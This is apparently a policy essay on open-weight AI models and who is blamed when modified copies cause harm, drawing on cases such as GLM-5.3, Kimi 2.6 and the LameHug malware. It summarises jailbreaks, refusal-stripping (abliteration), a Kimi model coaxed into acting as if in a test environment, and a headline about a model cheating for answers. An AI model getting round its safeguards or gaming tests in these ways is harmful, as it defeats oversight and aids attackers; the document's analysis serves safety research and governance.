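Supporters of open weights often see the ability to modify a model as the reason to publish it. Their most prominent joint statement is an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American research. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The number of companies that signed was more than 70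 in an early count and eventually passed 270, according to Microsoft.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They compare open weights with open-source software, which they credit with supporting most of the internet. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition, and want protections based on demonstrated harms instead of the assumption that closed systems are safer.

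The letter does not say who is responsible for what a modified copy does. Supporters of downstream responsibility can fill this gap with the view in dri.es' essay that people answer for the choices they control. The signatories want a company that adapts a model to own the value it creates, and it seems fair that the company should also answer for the damage. The signatories include Mistral AI, Hugging Face and a company listed as Venice, presumably Venice.ai. If so, the original developer, the hosting site and the deployer in the case 10a Labs described all signed the letter.

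Licences can express the same division. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a licence that adapts Apache-style wording, common in open-source software, to AI models. Under it, users take sole responsibility for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model, and they accept the risks. Anyone who passes on a changed version must state prominently that they changed it.

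A licence cannot bind a victim who never agreed to it, so some proposals rely on liability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system that would make cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that sell fine-tuning liable for foreseeable harms from defective or missing safeguards. It also cites a proposal to shield developers of lower-risk open models from much of the liability for other people's misuse, which implies less protection for developers of riskier ones. Making hosting companies liable could also put pressure on the original developer, because customers that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prefer models whose safeguards last.

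Other supporters object to the safeguards themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, compares an AI model to a search engine. He told NPR, in a story published by WXXI News, that criminals use models because models are "tools". He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights overall, grants that they are the only way for users to truly own an AI. From this point of view, tamper resistance lets the developer keep some control over a model it has given away.

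### What the Hugging Face breach supports

The practical case for this reply relies heavily on the investigation of the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which closed models refused to assist. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and the real attack commands in the log triggered the refusals. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The attackers' data, including the passwords and access keys in it, never left the company's systems.

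Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) quotes Nvidia's conclusion that defenders must be able to "inspect, adapt and run" advanced AI on their own infrastructure. The breach is good evidence that defenders need to run such models, but weaker evidence that they need to adapt them, because Hugging Face mentions no change to GLM-5.2 and had no apparent need to strip out its refusals. A version that resisted attempts to teach it about biological weapons would presumably have worked just as well. Tamper resistance would have been a handicap if Z.AI had used it to keep the model ignorant of hacking, since investigators need to understand attacks. Hugging Face cautioned that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

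### Amodei's answer to the letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a response on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He acknowledged that some people accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business.

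He disagreed with the letter on two points. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In both cases he thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he thought a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

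The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Both sides can also be right about safeguards. Outside researchers need access to the weights to study how a model fails and to test defences against tampering, so open release can make safeguards easier to invent, but it also makes them harder to keep in place. The comparison with open-source software fails here, because most people who run a web server want its security flaws fixed, while someone who has chosen an abliterated model does not want its refusals back.

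The software developer antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the least serious of AI's risks, and that the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face did. That ranking may be sound, but it does not settle who should pay when a modified copy causes harm.

The case for downstream responsibility is the only one of the three replies compatible with every factual premise of the argument. Its objection is to the assumption that the original developer ought to bear the cost of modified copies. Whether the alternative would work depends on how much of the harm passes through people whom a victim or a court can identify and who can pay. Courts can reach a company like Venice.ai. But Amodei's point about bans, that people who want to carry out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, applies equally to liability.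 If most serious harm comes from anonymous modifiers and users working offline, moving responsibility downstream would leave nobody to hold responsible for much of it.

Amodei wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He would rely on the results to judge whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules as a possible way to do so. The requirement would place a duty on the original developer while it still controls the weights, but it would reward lasting safeguards only if the testers also tried to remove them.

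## Who is blamed when a modified model is dangerous

The argument depends on other parties receiving much of the blame when a modified copy causes harm. The most direct evidence is how people have reacted to particular models. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, has an unusually full public record of such reactions.

The developer's incentives depend as much on what critics object to as on whom they blame. If critics fault the official checkpoint for answering harmful requests, the developer can satisfy them with better refusals. If they complain that anyone can strip the refusals out, only tamper resistance will satisfy them. If they object to the release itself, the developer can delay it or keep the weights closed. In the worked example, criticism of the official checkpoint raises Dₒ, criticism of removable safeguards raises the developer's share of blame, a, and criticism of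 the decision to publish lowers V, the gain from opening the weights.

### Z.AI's staged release

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.AI gave selected security partners early access under controlled conditions. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.AI's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, but nobody outside the early-access programme could download or modify the weights yet.

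*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a summary on the site ChinaTechNews, lists three layers of protection the company described: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Two weeks of work on all three would have made Z.AI's hosted service safer, but only the training work would have protected the downloadable model, because a download would normally not include the other two layers.

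*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls these guardrails temporary. It contrasts them with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.AI published its test scores, spent the two weeks evaluating the 320-billion-parameter model with vetted partners, and then released its weights to the public.

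Z.AI also attached a new licence, which the DeepLearning.AI article describes as an MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software. noze's *GLM-5.3* identifies an added condition: companies that sell access to the model as a service and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Everyone else may run the model, fine-tune it and make derivative works.

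The condition gives Z.AI some influence over the largest cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and are unlikely to sell a model with its refusals removed, but none over small modifiers, who are the most likely to do so. The licence therefore allows the kind of modification that critics would soon fault the company for.

### What CAISI and Anthropic found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agency called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American systems on a combination of cyber tests. Some of those systems were available only to vetted users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

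Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.AI had released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They judged that the lax safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

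They first cited the model's abilities. In 410 attempts to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 56 times. In another experiment, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

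They then tested the safeguards with simple techniques. Misleadingly describing the request's purpose got past the unmodified model's safeguards 64% of the time, and a second technique that also left the weights unchanged worked 92% of the time. Using a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed worked 100% of the time.

Two of the three results concern the official checkpoint of GLM-5.3. It refused blunt requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, but did badly once the requests were lightly disguised. Anthropic could have called the safeguards inadequate on this evidence alone, without making a modified copy.

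Press accounts give different refusal rates for the modified copy. Kumari reports that refusals fell from above 90% to around 3% and 2% on two of the three sets of harmful requests that Anthropic used. Tom's Hardware gives 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures could all be correct if they refer to different sets of requests or to an average. The modified model kept broadly similar general scientific abilities, so its makers had not made it comply by badly damaging it.

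The reports also differ on which model the cost applies to. Tom's Hardware reports that modifying the smaller Flash model cost about $4,400, or 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips. *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish report from DonanımHaber, gives the same sum for GLM-5.3 without distinguishing the two versions, and adds that Anthropic's researchers had no earlier experience with the technique. If the figure is for Flash, the full model would probably cost more to modify. A small company could still afford several times that amount, and several developers published modified versions within days of the launch.

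Tom's Hardware doubts that many attackers could use the result. It estimates that running the full model at a workable speed takes eight high-end chips, which rent for around $30 an hour, and that producing 100 million tokens this way would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This estimate is for a machine serving one user at a time. A company that serves many customers from the same chips can spread the cost among them, and one company had begun doing so three weeks before Anthropic's report.

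### Critics with an interest

Both of Z.AI's most prominent critics had something to gain from blaming it. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing. It also suggests, as speculation, that Anthropic's report might reflect growing hostility to open weights among closed developers that are losing customers to cheaper models. OpenAI, another competitor, had objected earlier, when its president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.

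CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is a rival of China. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, President Trump's AI Action Plan requires federal testing of advanced Chinese models, partly to track how widely other countries adopt them. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, the US commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

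These interests are a reason to check the findings, and others have supported some of them. Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested the official checkpoint on 13 simulated attacks that each took several dependent steps. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the previous version, also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, in earlier tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

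These results seem inconsistent with the refusal rate above 90% that Anthropic measured, but the tests probably differ in how openly harmful the requests look. Standard refusal tests use plainly criminal requests, while a simulated network may look to the model like an authorised security exercise. A model trained mainly to refuse plainly criminal requests would do well on standard tests and poorly on Irregular's. We would expect this pattern from a company improving what outsiders most often check, but a lack of time or skill would also produce it.

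The critics' interests matter more for the question of blame. A competitor has a reason to blame the company that trained the model, whereas a neutral observer might blame only whoever modified it. Developers of the most capable open-weight models will usually have such competitors, and a government that regards them as rivals, while developers of smaller models may have neither. The developer's share of blame in the worked example might therefore rise with the model's prominence, giving the strongest incentives to the developers whose models matter most. But blame from a rival may also be easier to dismiss, particularly for Chinese customers and officials who expect American institutions to criticise Chinese products.

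Z.AI seems to have said little in reply. Neither Kumari's article nor the one in Tom's Hardware includes a response from the company to Anthropic's report. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Irregular's results appeared in late October. The article also treats the findings as evidence about Chinese AI in general, and quotes an analyst on what China's AI industry should do. Such coverage extends the criticism to Z.AI's Chinese rivals, which may have behaved better or worse.

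### A company that sells the modified copy

In early September 2026, a startup called Abliteration.ai began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had modified to remove refusals. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company runs the model on its own systems and doesn't offer the modified weights for download. The company is therefore the modifier, host and deployer, and its customers need neither expertise nor expensive chips.

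Abliteration.ai markets its service for offensive cyber operations, authorised attack exercises and testing AI agents. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, quotes Devon, a co-founder, as saying defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible" by imitating bad actors. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares uncensored models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Customers can add their own restrictions through a moderation layer. The company says it is working on preventing violence, but it has not introduced robust identity checks. Some security firms value the service, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

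The critics blamed Abliteration.ai, as the argument predicts, and its co-founder defended the product. SC Media does not mention Z.AI, and Fame Systems mentions it only as the maker of the underlying model.

The same model, altered in the same general way, produced two different patterns of blame within a month. Anthropic's researchers modified their copy themselves as a test, so critics had no outside modifier to accuse and blamed Z.AI instead. Abliteration.ai gave them a named company with a product and a spokesperson. Diffuse blame may depend less on how many parties stand between a developer and a harm than on whether one of them is visible and profits from the modification. An anonymous account that uploads a modified copy for free is easy to overlook, which may leave the original developer as the only party journalists can name.

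### Kimi, Qwen and the criminal market

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported a different kind of failure in Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. CBS News describes it as a jailbreak. A researcher interfered with the instructions that govern how the model responds and got it to respond as if it were in a safe testing environment. Over a week, the model produced dangerous material on weapons and attacks. It also set up a second assistant with fewer restrictions.

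Nobody had altered Kimi's weights, so the failure could not be blamed on a modifier. Moonshot did not answer Mindgard's alert or CBS News's request for comment. Its silence suggests that being named is not always enough to make a developer respond, at least when the people asking are foreign.

The clearest example of actual misuse also involved an unmodified model. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team reported on LameHug, malware that it attributed to APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* describes how the attackers spread it from a compromised email account. The malware sent plain-language descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service, and the model turned them into attack commands. Generating the commands this way, rather than carrying them in the malware, helped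 it evade detection. A researcher at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial run.

The report on LameHug names Alibaba's model and Hugging Face's service as components but blames the hackers. Alibaba could reasonably say that it could not have known its model would be used this way. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would have helped little, because each request the malware sent could look like a routine computing task.

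Criminal sellers also give modified models new names, which hide the original developer until someone investigates and make it less likely that anyone traces a harm to its source. Cato Networks, a security company, reported in 2025 that sellers on a criminal forum were offering chatbots under the name WormGPT. It traced one to Grok, a closed model from xAI, and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. After the investigation, xAI could close the accounts that fed the Grok-based chatbot, but Mistral AI had no equivalent step.

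In a comparable case, people modified the open image model Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, and critics then put pressure on both its developers and the sites that hosted the modified copies.

| Case | Who altered the model | Who drew the criticism | Who faced questions | What the original developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, Anthropic's report | Anthropic, for its test; others had published copies | Z.AI | Z.AI, and governments, which Anthropic urged to test such models | Delayed the weights beforehand; no reported reply afterwards |
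| GLM-5.3, Irregular's tests | Nobody | Z.AI | Z.AI, from The Straits Times | Did not immediately respond |
| GLM-5.3, hosted without refusals | Abliteration.ai | Abliteration.ai | Its co-founder | No reported action |
| Kimi 2.6, Mindgard's jailbreak | Nobody | Moonshot | Moonshot, from Mindgard and CBS News | No reply |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, used by LameHug | Nobody | APT28 | Nobody reported | No reported action |

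The cases are few, and journalists and security firms chose them because they were newsworthy. The best test of the premise would be a case in which a modified copy seriously harms an identifiable victim and people then decide how much to blame the company that trained the original. None of these cases fits that description. Anthropic, Irregular and Mindgard all ran their tests in controlled settings, and the only real attack in the table used an unmodified model.

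### What the criticism rewards

Most of the criticism gives a developer reason to improve the official checkpoint. Irregular faulted GLM-5.3 for accepting every offensive task, SaferAI faulted its predecessor for the same thing, and Mindgard faulted Kimi for safeguards that a prompt could bypass. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI ran the weights locally, without the filters a hosted service might add, and found that the models complied with 95–100% of harmful requests when given publicly known jailbreak prompts, compared with 5–12% for American models. A developer could improve all of these results without making its safeguards harder to remove.

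Brockman's warning and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 are about how capable a freely available model has become. A developer can address that concern by publishing later or publishing less. Z.AI had already delayed publication before the criticism.

Anthropic's report comes closest to penalising removable safeguards. Anthropic measured refusals before and after modification and attributed the difference to Z.AI. It also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude, on which none of the techniques worked. That comparison is uneven for the modified copy, and a developer could match Claude's result most easily by keeping its own weights closed. Anthropic repeated Amodei's call for government testing and added that developers should put safeguards around models with advanced cyber skills, which they could do with either tamper resistance or restricted access.

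Z.AI would also have found it hard to build tamper resistance in this area. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and advertised the results, so filtering out knowledge of hacking would have removed the ability it was selling. Blame for modified copies pushes a company in this position towards keeping its weights closed, as in the last row of the worked example.

A column in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, predicts that everyone will have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos on a desktop computer. It argues that governments should concentrate on hardening public and private computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". On that view, the organisations that run vulnerable systems deserve the most blame, and a developer's safeguards matter little.

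### How people assign blame in experiments

Experiments can isolate the effect of an intermediary on blame, which news coverage cannot do. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) tested how people judge companies that cause harm directly or through someone else. In one scenario, a drug company could raise the price of a cancer drug itself or sell the rights to another firm that would raise it. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it acted through the other firm. People who compared the two versions side by side did not show this leniency.

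When people reflected on a case, they judged a company less harshly for acting through another party only to the extent that this suggested the company had less control or could not foresee the result. An open-weight developer gives up control of its model, but by choice, and it can easily foresee modification, since refusal-free copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days. If the findings carry over, people would blame the developer little after reading a short news item about a harmful chatbot, and more after reading a long investigation that set out what it knew when it published the model.

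In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of fatal accidents in cars that a human and an automated system controlled together. When only one of the two made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. This gives the premise about blame some indirect support, because harm done with a modified copy also combines a human's choice with a technical failure. A criminal's intent to harm should draw even more attention than a driver's carelessness. But the participants judged a machine that acted at the moment of the accident, whereas the developer of an open-weight model made its decision months before the harm.

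No one seems to have published an experiment in which people divide blame for a harm caused by a modified open-weight model. Researchers could easily design one by describing the same crime to different groups and varying whether the user relied on the official checkpoint or a modified copy, whether the modifier was a company or an anonymous account, and whether the developer had tested how easily its safeguards came off. The answers would provide a first estimate of a, whose value the worked example had to assume.

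### How developers see their own responsibility

Two interview studies asked people who build AI systems what they think they are responsible for. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos that place a real person's face in scenes that never happened. Contributors appealed to the principle that anyone may use free software for any purpose, and described the technology as neutral and as something others would build anyway. The study distinguishes harms that come from how software is written from harms that come from how people use it. Open code lets outsiders find and correct the first kind, but does little to discourage the second.

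When a model with its refusal training intact answers a dangerous question, that looks like a software fault, which outsiders can find and the developer can fix. If a copy with that training removed answers the same question, it looks like misuse. Developers who separate faults from misuse would regard this as someone else's act, even though their own choices determined how hard the model was to modify.

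Widder and Nafus (2023) found a similar attitude outside open source. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines lay outside their power or responsibility. Because companies assemble AI systems from components that many people work on, each engineer could treat a problem as belonging to someone earlier or later in the chain. Reputation and customers' wishes influenced which responsible practices engineers carried out.

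These engineers were describing their own sense of duty, not the blame that outsiders assign. Their answers still suggest that diffuse blame could affect tamper resistance even when nobody is weighing the company's reputation. A team that regards modified copies as other people's work may never ask how long its model's refusals will last under modification. Outside blame would then matter partly because it prompts the team to ask, and a single well-publicised tampering evaluation might do that even if the company lost no customers.

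## Whether safety tests look at modified models

Most critics of GLM-5.3 and Kimi 2.6 had tested unmodified models. The argument's second premise, that outsiders can easily see refusals but not tamper resistance, implies that this is normal. The premise would fail if the tests that shape a developer's reputation routinely covered modified copies, because removable safeguards would then lead to bad results.

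Even a test on a modified copy may reveal little about tamper resistance. If testers remove a model's refusals and then check how much the copy knows about weapons, they learn how dangerous the copy is. They learn how well the model resisted tampering only if they also record how much effort the removal took. Without that record, the test doesn't reward a developer for making safeguards harder to remove.

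### What a test of the official checkpoint misses

Developers run safety tests on one set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, points out that a model can pass these tests and still be modified into copies that would fail them. No mechanism exists for testing the copies before people use them, and each generation of copies drifts further from the version the developer tested. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its servers faces a similar attack, but it can detect this and withdraw access.

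In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measure what the usual test misses. Their published software strips a model's safeguards and tests it before and after. It estimates the model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two scores. The first is the model's accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, which are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The second is how often the model complies with 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the team generated. The safety gap is the stripped copy's product minus the official checkpoint's.

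Suppose a small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one answers 70%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests, so they look equally safe on a refusal test. If someone then strips the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, accuracy multiplied by compliance goes from 0.02 to 0.38 for the small model and from 0.035 to about 0.67 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap between the original and stripped models widened with size in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. A refusal test on the official checkpoint therefore becomes a worse guide to the danger of modified copies as models grow.

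The estimate is rough because it uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. It also measures what an attacker gains by removing the safeguards, but not the resources needed to remove them, although the team's own methods required few. The team either fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or used abliteration, which did less damage to the quality of ordinary answers.

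### What developers report

According to Dombrowski and colleagues, developers of leading open-weight models in mid-2025 typically tested only the finished, safety-trained version. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a brief evaluation in which the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations of its R1 model. As far as the team knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried removing the safeguards before testing.

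Four reviews cover more developers. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of popular models to see which safeguards they mentioned. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and so miss risks particular to open weights. Their review, for the American research organisation RAND, proposes four practices suited to open weights and checks who follows them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, records whether each company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers the most models, but in the least depth.

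| Review | Sample | What the reviewers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | The most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations, as of 15 October 2025 | Mentions of safeguards suited to open weights | None mentions tamper-resistance training; only gpt-oss reports tampering evaluations |
| Paskov and colleagues | 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 | Four proposed evaluation practices | One family meets all four; most meet none |
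| Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | Eight companies, seven of which had published some weights | Protection of safeguards from fine-tuning | "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* | The 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, as of 11 January 2026 | Safety information, use policies and licences | 75% have safety-specific fields; 21% refer to a use policy |

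The ten organisations in Casper and colleagues' sample include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Z.AI, but not Meta, Mistral AI or Moonshot. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, though some of these had added safety training late in the process instead of filtering the pretraining data. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had also released separate guard models, which screen requests and answers. Casper and colleagues left these out of their count because users can disable them. Guard models are useful to honest businesses, which may be why the companies built them. They are also the kind of protection one would expect if the argument is right, because they improve the product as the developer supplies it but do nothing about copies that others alter.

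RAND's count is the broadest on evaluation practice, and it shows that the gap persisted into 2026. It combines four practices, so it doesn't give the number of developers that ran tampering evaluations. It also ends before GLM-5.3's release.

The Future of Life Institute's entries bear most directly on reputation because the Institute publishes them company by company. Its July 2025 edition recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards for DeepSeek, Google and Meta, and this had not changed by November. For its entries on open weights, the Institute cites download and documentation pages rather than its own tampering tests, so a developer that had made its model somewhat harder to modify would need to advertise the fact to get a different entry. Companies that kept their best models closed received the phrase "Frontier model weights protected", so a developer could get a better entry simply by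 no longer publishing its best weights.

The model-card study counted safety-related terms, so a card could score well without describing any tests. The study also examined safety sections more closely and found that they often rely on general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, and omit the conditions under which the safeguards fail. It found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety documentation it has, which depended much more on who developed the model. If downloaders were rewarding careful documentation, the more popular models would probably have had more of it.

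These reviews are only partly independent. Stephen Casper is an author of both the RAND review and the survey of ten developers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites both works to support its statement that analysis of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning is "currently uncommon in practice". Their agreement is still persuasive, since anyone could refute their shared claim by pointing to published tampering evaluations, but it is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

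### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The main exception is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how a team at the company acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. This goes well beyond what most people who modify models do.

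For biology, the team assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever works over repeated attempts. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, the team trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text.

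The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a capability threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Gpt-oss offered at most a marginal increase in biological capability over existing open-weight models.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, performed comparably. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

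These figures suggest that releasing gpt-oss changed little, because an attacker who could not get it had other open models that were nearly as good. They also suggest, less reassuringly, that several freely available models were approaching expert performance on this kind of question. OpenAI treated the comparison with existing models as the relevant one and published the weights.

OpenAI also showed an early draft of the study to outside reviewers. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether the method could show that an attacker might fine-tune gpt-oss-120b up to the High threshold. Its review covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, two of the three categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The review gave outsiders some reason to trust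 the measurements, but OpenAI still decided how much danger was acceptable.

None of this made gpt-oss harder to modify. Zhang describes the study as an assessment of tamper resistance, but Wallace and colleagues wanted to find how capable a determined attacker could make the model. They weren't looking for the cheapest way to remove its safeguards, or for a way to make removal more expensive. OpenAI had also tried filtering the training data, with little effect. Three months after the release, the Future of Life Institute gave gpt-oss the same entry as every other open-weight model in its review.

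In the worked example's terms, the study is an attempt to estimate Dₘ, the damage that modified copies could do, and it does not change t, the model's tamper resistance. A developer that estimates Dₘ to be low has no reason to build tamper resistance, whoever takes the blame. With the example's numbers, even a developer that bears all of the blame will build none if Dₘ is 4 or less, because the loss of flexibility is at least as large as the damage prevented. OpenAI's decision not to go further is therefore equally consistent with diffuse blame and with a sincere belief that modified copies of this particular model would add little to the danger.

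The study counts against a strong version of the second premise, because a developer can choose to reveal how dangerous modified copies of its model are, as OpenAI did. But this did not quickly become normal practice. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM also have reputations to protect, yet none of them reported tampering evaluations for the models in Casper and colleagues' sample. Some of those models were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b and probably less dangerous, so their developers may have seen less need for the test.

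### Rules that developers set for themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety policy. Zhang describes these policies as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model's abilities have passed a stated threshold, the company promises to apply particular safeguards, such as limiting access to verified users, or to withhold the model. Nearly all published policies have thresholds for biological or similar weapons and for offensive hacking. Whether companies will keep these commitments under commercial pressure is largely unknown.

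A policy of this kind encourages a developer to measure how dangerous a modified copy could be, because the result determines whether the threshold applies. It does not reward tamper resistance below the threshold. Above it, an open-weight developer can try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model, make the safeguards hard to remove, or withhold the weights. Withholding them is often easiest for a company with a profitable hosted service.

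In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues set out rules specifically for open weights. They treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. They also recognise that a flaw in one popular model can spread into many products whose makers may never install a corrected version. Casper was among those who gave feedback on the framework, so researchers' criticisms have at least reached a document that carries Z.AI's name.

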